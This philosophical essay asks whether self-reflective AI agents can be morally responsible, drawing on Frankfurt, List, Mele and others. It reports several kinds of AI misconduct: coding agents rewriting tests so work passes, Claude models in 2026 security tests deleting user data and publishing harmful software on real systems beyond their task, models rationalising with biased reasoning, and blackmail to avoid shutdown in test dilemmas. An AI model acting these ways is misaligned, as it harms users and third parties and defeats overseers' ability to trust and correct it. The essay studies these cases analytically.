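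When someone points out that a model took a shortcut, the model may write that it was dishonest, that it let the pressure to succeed override its judgement, and that it will do better. We would take this as fairly good evidence of self-evaluation if a person wrote it. But models learn from huge numbers of human apologies, confessions and diaries. Lindsey writes that this gives them "a playbook for *acting* like introspective agents", whether or not they are.

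Evidence supports a hypothesis only if the evidence would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. Suppose that models which really evaluate their motives write such a confession 90 percent of the time, and that models which have only learned how confessions go write one 85 percent of the time. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after reading a confession, be 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.85), or about 51 percent, confident that the model evaluates its motives. That is barely more than the 50 percent she started with, even if the confession is moving and entirely apt.

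Models have also learned the excuses people make. In Ozer and Nti's dilemmas, answers that chose the shortcut contained about 146 times as many of the justifications that criminologists find in offenders as answers that refused it. Models' explanations also don't reliably give the real cause of an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the correct answer in every example was the first option. The models learned to choose the first option but generally gave other reasons for their choices.

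Denials are no more reliable. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained only to predict text cannot tell whether a thought has been injected, but it gains this ability when developers train it on which answers people prefer. Training models to refuse some requests also seems to teach them to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the internal pattern behind refusals from Google's Gemma 3 27B, its detection rate for injected thoughts rose from 11 to 64 percent, while its false alarm rate rose from 0 to 7 percent.

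*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found that a Qwen model almost always denied an injection, even though its activations showed signs that it had detected one. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9 percent of injections, up from 0.3 percent, with hardly any more false alarms. The denial "I have no inner states to report" may therefore be as much a learned response as "I am ashamed of what I did".

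Better evidence would come from changing a model's motives and checking whether its self-assessment changes too. Ward describes a first step. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models could then report that they took risks, although the training examples never mentioned risk-taking. A researcher could similarly train a coding agent to care more about passing tests. The agent's description of itself should change with the motive, and it should be more accurate than the guess of another model that has read the same transcripts.

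That would show self-monitoring of a motive. For self-evaluation, the agent would also have to judge the motive, and its judgment would have to stay the same when the question is reworded but change in response to reasons. For example, it might think worse of its eagerness to pass tests after learning that faked results had harmed users, but not merely because the person asking sounds disapproving.

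To govern itself, the agent would have to change what it does because of its verdict, even when nobody asks for the verdict and when acting on it puts the agent at a disadvantage. For example, it might ask for the test file to be made read-only and complete fewer tasks as a result. Since training alone could produce that request, we would also need the kind of evidence about mechanisms that Singh and colleagues ask for. If researchers could find the internal state behind the verdict and switch it off without affecting the agent's skills or its knowledge of the rules, an agent that had been governing itself should go back to editing the tests.

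## Whether reflection makes an agent responsible

Even if experiments showed that a coding agent judges its own motives and acts on those judgments, whether it was responsible for rewriting a test file would still depend on what "responsible" means. The philosopher David Shoemaker distinguishes three senses: attributability, answerability and accountability. An action is attributable to someone if it expresses what she cares about or stands for. She is answerable for it if others can ask for her reasons and expect her to defend or reconsider them. She is accountable for it if others may fairly blame or punish her.

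An action can be attributable to someone who has not reflected. A man who laughs at a colleague's stammer shows contempt, even if he has never thought about his attitude to people who stammer. Frankfurt would say that the contempt is not fully the man's own unless he identifies with it, but the colleague has still learned what the man thinks of him. The coding agent's edit would likewise be attributable to it if it cared more about passing tests than about giving the user a working program. Attributability here requires a first-order motive, but not self-monitoring, self-evaluation or self-government.

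To be answerable for his laugh, the man must also know that he laughed and why, which is self-monitoring. To defend the laugh or take it back, he must judge whether his reason was good, which is self-evaluation. He does not have to behave better afterwards. The unwilling addict can answer honestly for taking the drug each time and still take it again.

Accountability seems to require self-government as well, because it is unfair to blame someone for ignoring a demand that she could not have understood or acted on. But an agent needs only the ability to govern itself, so failing to reflect is no excuse if it could have reflected. For example, a driver who never wonders whether she is too tired to drive is still to blame, because she should have wondered.

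### From intentional agents to moral agents

Dennett thought a higher-order mind was necessary for responsibility. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List gives a fuller account, in which an intentional agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets three further conditions. First, it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements, which makes it a moral agent. Second, it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or could reasonably get it. Third, it controls which option it takes. A fox fails the first condition, and a brainwashed person may fail the second.

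The first condition combines self-evaluation and self-government, but the judgements it involves are about choices rather than desires. A nurse who reports a colleague's mistake because patients are at risk meets this condition even if she has no view about her own motives. So List's moral agents do not need Frankfurt's second-order volitions.

List thinks some companies already meet all three conditions. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank and nearly two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were terrible, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. List would hold the company itself responsible. A company can hear an objection, discuss it in an ethics committee and change its policy. List borrows Philip Pettit's word "conversable" for agents that others can challenge with reasons and that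 can give reasons in return, an idea close to answerability.

Something is not responsible for a harm just because we need someone to blame. List points out that a hurricane is not responsible for the damage it does, even if nobody else is. Companies also differ from machines, because a company's committee consists of people who can already tell right from wrong. List replies that a company is conversable if the company as a whole responds to reasons, however it does so. A conversable machine would have to do the same, but the example of companies is no evidence that a machine could. List does not claim that any machine does yet.

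The philosopher Miguel Ángel Sebastián, whose view Semler (2025) describes briefly in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, adds that a moral agent must be able to represent itself in the first person, because otherwise it cannot be aware of its actions as its own. The coding agent that reads about process 4127 without realising that it is process 4127 could judge that the process acted badly, but it could not answer for what the process did. Sebastián leaves open whether such self-representation requires consciousness.

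### Commitments and how to test them

It is hard to tell whether a machine responds to moral judgements or has merely learned to behave as if it did. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test that does not require us to find beliefs or desires in the machine. On this view, an agent is accountable if it has a strong enough commitment to the relevant norm. A commitment is more than a habit of complying. A person committed to honesty may sometimes lie, but she must be prepared to criticise herself for lying, or accept criticism from others, and to try to do better.

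The test depends on resource-rationality. A system's way of pursuing a goal is resource-rational if no other way would do better in the same environment under the same constraints. A constraint is any fact about the system that impedes its performance, such as a small memory, hunger or a misleading message in its input. A chess program that looks five moves ahead may use the best rule of thumb for five moves. If an engineer lets it look fifty moves ahead, it may need a different rule to remain resource-rational.

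A system has an unbounded meta-reflective capacity toward a goal if it remains resource-rational whichever of its constraints someone changes, and a bounded capacity if this holds for only some of them. Fleig-Goldstein argues that such a capacity is both sufficient and necessary for commitment to the goal. It is sufficient because commitment means persisting despite setbacks and doing better when one can, and a system with the capacity does both. It is necessary because a system that gives up as soon as things get harder was never committed.

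To run the test, an experimenter chooses a goal and a setting, adds or removes a constraint, and checks whether the system does as well as its new constraints allow. If its performance stays the same, the experimenter also needs some sign that it had to adapt. Doing equally well in an exam with 45 minutes instead of an hour is such a sign, but doing so on paper of a different colour is not. Fleig-Goldstein gives an old example of a machine passing the test. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 was 7, OpenAI's GPT-3 often agreed, while GPT-4 kept to the right answer.

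The test also ranks some commitments by strength. Suppose one vegan eats meat only when starving, and another eats it when starving or when refusing would offend a host. The first has the stronger commitment, because any condition that defeats it also defeats the second vegan's, but not the reverse. The test cannot rank the first vegan against a third who eats meat only to avoid offending a host.

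Whether a failure deserves blame depends on the constraint that caused it. A driver is excused if she misses a speed limit sign because another car is overtaking dangerously. If she missed it because she was upset about work, she deserves a ticket but is still a competent driver. If she keeps driving drunk, she should lose her licence, since she has shown she is not competent. Fleig-Goldstein thinks these categories depend mainly on what an agent can reasonably improve about itself.

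Despite its name, a meta-reflective capacity does not require reflection. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a stream might have a weak commitment of this kind, because it finds another way downhill when someone blocks it. Weak commitments do not make anything responsible, but the stream also lacks reflection, which a stronger commitment would not necessarily give it. The delivery machine from the earlier section could adapt to a failing battery, bad maps and closed roads, and so have a very strong commitment to delivering parcels, without ever considering whether the deliveries are worth the noise.

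The test can also miss what an action expresses. A clerk might keep honest accounts for years, under all sorts of pressure, so that her employer will trust her with enough money to be worth stealing. Fleig-Goldstein would say that she is committed to honest accounts as part of a deeper commitment to deceive. That may be so, but we would not praise her for honesty, and we could not discover her motive by testing how well she keeps accounts.

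A commitment also seems unnecessary for blame. A swindler who understands why fraud is wrong but does not care is not committed to honesty. On Fleig-Goldstein's account, if nothing would make the swindler care, she is incompetent and we should restrain her without blaming her. Most people would blame her because she understood and did not care. List's conditions allow for this, provided she could act on what she understood. Fleig-Goldstein's test is better suited to deciding how far to rely on a system than to deciding whether it deserves blame.

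### Whether a responsible agent has to feel anything

Some philosophers think that a machine could not be responsible, however much it governed itself, unless it was also conscious, meaning that it felt like something to be that machine. According to Semler, Kenneth Himma holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" and argues that they cannot be autonomous or respond to reasons because they are not sentient. This view has some force, because a machine could learn that causing pain is wrong, much as it learns that bishops move diagonally, without grasping why pain matters.

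Semler replies by considering each capacity that moral agency requires. An agent needs beliefs and desires in order to act. But someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. She can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without the desire feeling like anything. A moral agent also needs moral concepts, but people can have the concept of grief without ever having lost anyone. Semler argues that neither responding to moral reasons nor understanding them requires conscious experience. The agent must still have information available for reasoning and memory, which some philosophers call access consciousness, but this need not feel like anything.

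Semler infers that there could be an agent whose beliefs and desires all involve no feeling, because some beliefs and desires involve none. This inference is doubtful. A shop that can stay open when any one employee is absent can't necessarily stay open when all of them are. The woman's belief about Switzerland may count as a belief partly because she is a conscious being who could bring it to mind. Semler's examples shift the burden of proof to people who say that agency requires feeling, but they do not show that agency is possible without it.

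Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, objects that requiring inner states runs into the problem of other minds. We cannot observe other people's feelings either, yet we hold them responsible. However, we have better grounds for attributing feelings to other people, because they have bodies like ours and cry out when hurt without being taught to. A language model learns to describe pain from text, so its descriptions are weaker evidence of feeling, and so are its confessions.

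Consciousness is most plausibly required for accountability. Blame and punishment usually aim to make a wrongdoer feel something, and a machine without feelings could not feel guilty or suffer a penalty. Tollon argues that a machine could be responsible whether or not anyone could punish it. A murderer who dies before trial was still responsible, but the murderer was the kind of being that punishment could have affected. Semler also accepts that some forms of responsibility depend on consciousness, even though moral agency does not.

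Feeling and reflection can occur separately. Newborn babies can feel pain before they can judge their motives, and a machine might be able to judge its motives without feeling anything. If Himma and Véliz are right, reflection may still be necessary for responsibility, but it is not enough.

### Resentment and repair

P. F. Strawson took a different approach in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), arguing that holding people responsible consists in practices like resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which need no further theory to justify them. Resentment is a response to ill will or indifference, so we don't resent someone who treads on our hand by accident, even though it hurts just as much as if she had meant to. We also drop resentment toward a small child or someone who is severely deranged, and instead take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, trying to manage, treat or train them.

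Ill will and indifference are first-order attitudes, so a wanton could have either. But resentment also includes a demand for better treatment, and it only makes sense to address a demand to something that can understand it and act on it. This is a good reason to exempt small children from resentment, and it brings back the requirement that a responsible agent at least be able to evaluate and govern itself.

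Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a set of course notes based on an example by Susan Wolf, turns these attitudes into an argument about machines. It is never rational to take the objective attitude towards an agent. It is rational to take it towards machines, as a mechanic does towards a car, so machines are not agents. According to the notes, the argument applies only to the machines we have had so far. The first premise is also too strong, since a gamekeeper can take a purely objective attitude towards a fox, which is still an agent when it hunts. The argument works better if its conclusion is that machines are not responsible agents, but then we need to know which machines could meet a demand. Users' anger at coding agents does not show that those agents could, since people also get angry with cars.

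Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a kind of accountability without minds in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). On their view, something is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. People can then hold it accountable by identifying it as the source of the harm and correcting it, disconnecting it or deleting it. None of this requires reflection, but being accountable in this sense is different from deserving blame. A vet can identify a dog as dangerous and put it down without thinking that the dog deserves it.

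Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems cannot be moral agents because they lack the mental states that produce intentions to act. She still thought they matter morally because they carry out the intentions of designers and users, which raises the separate question of how much responsibility their makers bear. Floridi and Sanders could accept that computers lack such mental states, so the disagreement is largely about what "moral agent" should mean. If a language-model agent had its own intentions, Johnson's main reason for excluding it would no longer apply, but we would still have to find out whether it could judge those intentions.

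### Models that broke into real systems

In 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Their task was to find hidden information on a fictional company's computers. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents that July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything.

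In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment. Claude Opus 4.7 had mistaken a real company for the fictional one with nearly the same name, and downloaded and deleted user data. Claude Mythos 5 had published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Mythos 5 kept writing that all this was a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, they classified 79 percent as coming from real systems. During the incident, only about 1 percent of the model's steps had clearly stated that the systems were real.

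Anthropic also replayed the records from chosen points, with changes, to see what would have stopped the models:

| Model | Addition to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that a system was real | Often said that it might be real, but went on about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never published the software by the original route |
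| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits just before its next step | Stopped in 90 percent of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three steps earlier | Stopped in 40 percent |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | Went on in 67 percent, compared with 69 percent without it |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Went on in 23 percent, mostly only reading |
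| Opus 4.7 | A direct ban | Stopped every time |

This is close to the test that Fleig-Goldstein proposes, with staying within the task's limits as the goal. Mythos 5 had some commitment to that goal, but three steps of its own work were often enough to override that commitment. Whether this failure was forgivable would depend on whether Mythos 5 could have improved by itself. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 percent. That improvement probably came from Anthropic's changes to the training, so it does not show that Mythos 5 could have reformed itself.

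The models were answerable to different degrees. Anthropic stopped Opus 4.7's recorded run at various points and asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system. It answered yes 75 percent of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company, the model always answered that it did not. The second question was strongly leading, but the model evidently could apply the standard. In replays without such questions, it raised the issue only 1.5 percent of the time, and in this respect it resembles the driver who never wonders whether she is too tired.

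Mythos 5 responded worse, and seemed to defend its plan more than reconsider it. When it admitted that its actions might do real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 percent of the time.

An admission of bias can also be misleading. Anthropic gave newer models the records of these incidents as if they were their own and asked whether the reasoning had been biased. Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 admitted bias nearly every time. They judged the reasoning correctly, but it was another model's. If Sebastián is right that a responsible agent must be aware of its own actions as its own, an admission is poor evidence of responsibility when the model would make it just as readily about someone else's actions.

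### What it means to call a model reckless

Anthropic concluded that the incidents showed two faults, which it called recklessness and biased reasoning. It defined recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. This definition describes a pattern of behaviour, so calling something reckless commits us only to expecting it to behave the same way in similar situations. A robot mower that does not slow down near children is reckless by this definition.

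In ordinary speech and in criminal law, a reckless person usually knows that she is taking a serious risk and takes it anyway. Calling a model reckless in this sense implies that it believed its actions might do harm, but not that it had any view about its own motives, so a wanton could be reckless too. There is some evidence that Mythos 5 had such a belief. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged possible real effects in up to 88 percent of its answers to Anthropic's questions, but much less often later. Anthropic had said in July that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew this, saying it should not have relied only on what Claude said it believed. The same caution applies to Mythos 5's admissions of risk.

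Anthropic also called Mythos 5's assessment of its situation negligent, which implies less about its state of mind. A referee whom List quotes explains that negligence law compares someone's conduct with an objective standard of care. A machine could fall below that standard without understanding it, and the people who use the machine might then be liable. Semler similarly separates wrongness from responsibility, since some agents may be able to act wrongly without being fit to blame. But Semler argued in 2025 that existing AI systems could not even act wrongly, because they lacked mental states and so did not act.

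The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent model failures. The configuration error explains how the models reached real systems but not why they carried on, so it does not settle whether the models were responsible.

Reflection matters more to the charge of biased reasoning, which Anthropic defined as interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is doing. Like the hunter whose anger makes hunting seem justified, the model would have to notice that its drive to finish the task was distorting its judgement in order to correct the bias. An unreleased research model in one of the incidents could do this when asked. It had decided that the internet was a replica. When Anthropic suggested that it was holding signs of reality to a higher standard than signs of a replica, it conceded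 at least some bias every time and changed its mind 28 percent of the time. We could blame it for the bias only if we thought it could have noticed without being asked, and Anthropic's experiments do not show that.

The models' circumstances also matter, as they would for a person. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command that let it give up without penalty, the model gave up every time within four steps of losing its original target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command did not work. If the model can be blamed at all, those attempts would count in its favour, but they would not excuse breaking into someone else's computer, because it could have spent the rest of the session doing something harmless.

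## Whether values given by designers can be a machine's own

Suppose a future coding agent notices, without being prompted, that its drive to finish a task is distorting its judgement, decides that this is a bad way to work, and stops. One could object that a company gave it the standards it judged by. If those standards are not the agent's own, perhaps it deserves no credit for stopping and would have deserved no blame for carrying on.

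### The manipulation argument

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) apply a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele to robots. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours every day and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth has thought for years about how she wants to live, and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers, who secretly erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and endorses her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant respect.

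Further reflection would not help Beth, because she would be reflecting with the values that the brainwashers gave her. This suggests an argument about machines:

1. If someone secretly implants a person's values, including her views about which desires should move her, she is not responsible for acting on them.
2. A machine's makers implant its values in a relevantly similar way.
3. So a machine is not responsible for acting on its values, however well it reflects.

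More capable machines would not weaken this argument. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that critics usually name some capacity that robots lack, and engineers reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that robots could have consciousness, emotions and the ability to criticise their own values. They still doubt that such robots would be responsible, because engineers would have given them these capacities.

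### Whether Beth's past matters

Frankfurt would reject the first premise. He holds a structural view, on which responsibility depends only on how an agent's mind is organised now. If someone is wholeheartedly behind the desire he acts on, Frankfurt writes, "it really does not matter how he got that way". He adds that the person's desires must be fairly well integrated with the rest of his mind. Beth's desires are, since the brainwashers removed everything that conflicted with them. So if she misses a friend's wedding to finish a paper, Frankfurt would hold her responsible.

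On historical views, two people in the same state of mind can differ in responsibility because of how they came to be in it. Mele (2025) defends such a view in *Moral Responsibility* with the case of a woman who has worked hard to become exceptionally kind. Manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer overnight, without her consent, and she acts on them in the morning. It is hard to blame her, even though she now has no reservations about what she does.

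According to Mele, a person is not responsible for an action if all of the following are true. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and she was responsible for having those values. Manipulators then suddenly reversed them. Her new values either leave her unable to do otherwise, or leave her able only because of other values that the manipulators also implanted.

This condition requires only that an agent lack a certain kind of past. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza set a more demanding condition, that the agent must have taken responsibility for the way she makes decisions. She does this by coming to see that her choices have effects and that others can fairly praise or resent her for them. She must base these beliefs on evidence, such as the results of her past actions.

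Mele doubts that it matters so much where the beliefs came from. He imagines Phil, a generous man who has long believed on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief while he sleeps, and the next day he helps build a house for charity, as he often does. Few people would say that Phil deserves no credit because he acquired his new belief in the wrong way.

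The killer's case does not settle the machine's, because the manipulators destroyed a character the woman had made for herself, and a new machine has no earlier character to destroy. Mele's condition therefore does not excuse the machine. It is more like what philosophers call an instant agent, which comes into existence with its beliefs and values already in place. In one of Mele's examples, technicians grow an unconscious human body for years and then give it a copy of a normal adult's psychology, including false memories. It lives for one minute, during which it must make a serious moral decision. Mele says he does not know whether it would be responsible for that decision. Fischer and Ravizza's condition is harder for machines to meet. A coding agent that keeps no record of earlier sessions could learn from the results of its own actions only within a single session.

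### Values that an agent cannot give up

Hakli and Mäkelä rely on another of Mele's ideas, from his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). A value is practically unsheddable if the agent cannot voluntarily get rid of it or greatly weaken it. In Mele's view, if she did not arrange this herself, the value is not authentically hers. He imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values. The devil compels her to have those values, even though she had no earlier judgement for him to bypass.

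According to Hakli and Mäkelä, robots are in this position. Designers have to give a robot some objective, such as a reward to maximise, or it will have no motivation to do anything, including learn. Whatever it learns afterwards depends on that objective. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they conclude that robots cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires, because robots are engineered.

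One objection is that people are in the same position. No baby chooses to want food, comfort or company, and a child's later learning depends on such wants. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that only manipulative outside influences undermine autonomy. But they also say that the source of the compulsion need not be an agent. In that case evolution could compel a baby just as the devil compels his creature, and the argument may imply that no one is responsible for what they do.

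Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that people can outgrow the values they were given. They describe a boy whose tyrannical father raises him to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, begins to question what he is doing, and ends up a peace activist who has given up nearly all his old values. They ask whether we can even imagine a robot doing this. But even the soldier presumably still cares about some of the things he cared about as a boy, or he would have had no reason to change.

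It is also unclear whether a language model has an objective it cannot give up. The reward is part of the training software, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights. The finished model need not have reward as its goal, just as someone whose parents praised her for being tidy may now care about tidiness rather than praise. Finding out whether a model can give up a value requires studying the finished model.

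In another of Mele's examples, Athena comes into existence by magic with all her values in place. She did no more to acquire them than the devil's creature did, but unlike the creature, she can shed any of them. Mele sees no obstacle to her having those values autonomously, if such a being is possible. So even on this historical view, whether a being without a past has its values autonomously depends mostly on its present abilities. The delivery machine from an earlier section resembles the devil's creature, because it judges every proposed change by the number of parcels delivered. A machine that could drop a goal after finding good reasons against it would be more like Athena.

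### Whether a looser design leaves enough freedom

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also compares design with manipulation, but allows an exception. He distinguishes limiting what someone can do from controlling what she can want. Suppose a man wants his rival to suffer and would secretly step in if his assistant tried to do anything other than harm the rival. If the assistant decides by herself to ruin the rival's reputation, she is responsible, although she had no harmless option. If the man has manipulated her so that she can only form intentions to harm the rival, she is not responsible. Courtenage thinks design similarly controls what a machine can want, because it supplies the beliefs and desires from which the machine chooses.

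Companies also have designers, but Courtenage thinks they avoid the problem because their members have wills that the founders did not design. A board can adopt an environmental policy because its members have come to care about rivers. A machine's developers can also revise its goals, but they are not parts of the machine. Courtenage argues that if the machine revises itself, it evaluates each revision by its original design and so never becomes independent of that design.

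People can't set aside everything they were given either. As Watson argued, a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. So a machine should not be excused just because it starts its criticism from values it was given, provided that it can criticize those values in turn.

Courtenage makes an exception for designs that are general enough. He imagines a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself. They give it a general definition of happiness, so that it can recognise happy people and learn from them how to reach its goal. Such a robot might have enough freedom to be responsible, just as people do despite their teachers' influence. He does not say how general the design would have to be.

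But a general goal can be as hard to give up as a specific one. "Make people happy" allows far more actions than "deliver parcels", yet a robot given the first goal might be unable to consider whether anything besides happiness matters. A robot with many specific instructions might be freer if it could question each of them.

Courtenage also says that a design must give the makers assurance that the machine will achieve their goal. Makers of language models have no such assurance, as the models that rewrote tests against instructions show. But the makers' poor control does not make a machine free. If the dean's brainwashers had accidentally left Beth obsessed with golf instead, her love of golf would be no more her own than her love of work.

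### When training becomes brainwashing

Dennett asked when training stops making people more responsible and becomes brainwashing, which makes them less so. He answered that it depends on whether the person can still think for himself afterwards, that is, whether he can still respond to reasons, new evidence and further considerations. He also held that a being with an invented past would have the same moral standing as one with the same abilities and a real past. So he agrees with Frankfurt that history does not matter in itself, but he would not accept wholeheartedness as enough. A cult member may be wholeheartedly devoted to his leader and unable to respond to arguments against him. If Beth could still be persuaded that she was working too much, Dennett's test would count in favour of holding her responsible.

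To apply this test to a current model, we need to know how developers give it values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. Once a model has learned to predict text, Anthropic trains it on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Other language models write these texts. Anthropic then trains the model on sample conversations and finally uses reinforcement learning.

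Kutasov and colleagues trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They then gave each copy fictional dilemmas in which it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and measured how often it took the unethical option.

| Additional training | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | About 3% |
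| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The AI behaved well in every example dilemma, so the improvement from 15 to 3 percent came from what it said about its choice. The advice examples were much less like the test, because the user had the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test, and the model trained on advice also did best in a broader check for misconduct.

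Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, has been less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues themselves give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

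Poor generalisation also counts against a machine's values being its own on structural views, because Frankfurt requires a person's desires to be well integrated. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions about values differently when they asked what "Claude" thinks rather than what "you" think. We would doubt that honesty was part of a woman's character if it depended on what people called her. So a machine's values might not be its own because they are too patchy, whoever put them there.

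Different stages of training can also conflict. Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating. A company could therefore teach a coding agent why faking results is wrong, then reward it for faking them in the next stage.

### Giving reasons and giving verdicts

A learner who is given a reason along with a verdict can use the reason to criticize the teacher, which a verdict alone doesn't allow. If a parent only tells a child "don't hit your brother", the child may learn not to hit him, or not to hit him while anyone is watching. If the parent adds "because it hurts him", the child can work out that cruel teasing is also wrong, and he can object when the parent slaps him.

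In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that identical training on how to behave could also teach two models different values if the models had first been trained on different documents about the values their developers intended.

But a model can learn from an argument without finding it convincing. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the text more probable, whether the argument is good or bad. Whether training on reasons differs in kind from training on verdicts therefore depends on what the model can do afterwards. It might weigh reasons, or it might only have learned to write and act like someone who does. The results in the table fit both possibilities.

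An experiment could help to show whether a model weighs reasons as it learns. Researchers could train one copy of the model on good arguments for a rule and another on bad arguments for the same rule that are just as long and fluent. If the model weighs reasons, the good arguments should have more effect. The copy trained on them should also make exceptions to the rule where the arguments don't apply, and give up the rule if it discovers that the arguments rest on a mistake.

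Unlike the dean, Anthropic is open about shaping its models' values. *Claude's new constitution* expresses the hope that future models will see the document as an honest attempt to explain "the reasons we shape Claude in the ways we do". Openness does not turn implanting into persuasion, since Beth's values would still be Ann's even if the dean confessed. But his confession would give her a reason to re-examine them, and a model that can read about its own training has the same reason, though it may not be able to act on it.

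A human upbringing also starts without the child's consent. Mele observes that if people could be responsible only for actions that came from something they were already responsible for, no child could become responsible for anything. His example is Mickey, a kind little boy who is perhaps just old enough to deserve some credit for helping a playmate. The philosopher Michael McKenna argues that children get their starting values only by luck, so it makes no difference how they got them. Mele disagrees. If manipulators gave Mickey a bully's values overnight, it would seem unfair to blame him for being cruel the next morning. Before he was responsible for anything, Mickey had learned from the effects of his behaviour and adjusted it, so he had some part in forming the values that the manipulators erased.

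Reinforcement learning also lets a model learn from the effects of what it does, but its developers decide which effects earn reward. Mickey can learn from effects his parents need not have planned, such as a playmate crying when Mickey hits him. He will also spend years among people who disagree with his parents, while a model's weights normally stay fixed once its developers release it. These differences give a child more opportunity to make his values his own. They are differences of degree, and developers could reduce them by letting a model keep learning, though they would then have less control over what it came to value.

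### Two switches and one light

Even if a machine could be responsible for acting on its values, its makers need not be any less responsible. In a footnote to his 1971 essay, Frankfurt describes a light with two switches, either of which turns it on. Two people who don't know about each other flick them at the same moment. Each is fully responsible for the light going on, though neither is solely responsible. Frankfurt thinks the same can be true of the willing addict and someone who deliberately made him an addict.

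A machine and its maker are less independent than the two people at the switches, because the maker causes the harm through the machine. A closer comparison is a gang leader who raises a boy to be a killer. When the boy grows up and murders someone, his guilt does not reduce the leader's. So if a coding agent were fully to blame for faking a result, the company that trained it to value passing tests above honesty could be fully to blame too.

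This does not show that the machine meets the conditions for blame. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot share responsibility, even when they act with people.

It might be that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias gave this problem its best-known form in 2004, when he described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. As Hakli and Mäkelä explain, we traditionally hold people responsible only if they had control over what happened and knew what they were doing. The makers and users of a learning system often cannot predict its behaviour, so they seem to lack both control and knowledge, even as a group. According to the manipulation argument, the machine isn't responsible either, because its makers had too much influence on its values.

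But makers can be to blame without foreseeing the particular harm. A company that knows its coding agents sometimes rewrite tests can be at fault for releasing them without safeguards, even if it could not have known which user's file they would change. That leaves a gap in responsibility only where nobody could reasonably have expected that kind of harm, and some of those harms are simply accidents.

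Pope Leo XIV raised a more practical concern in October 2026. He told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News). A company might say that its agent, now legally a person, caused the damage, though the agent had no money to pay for it. Frankfurt's switches show that this would be a bad excuse, but a court or the public might still accept it.

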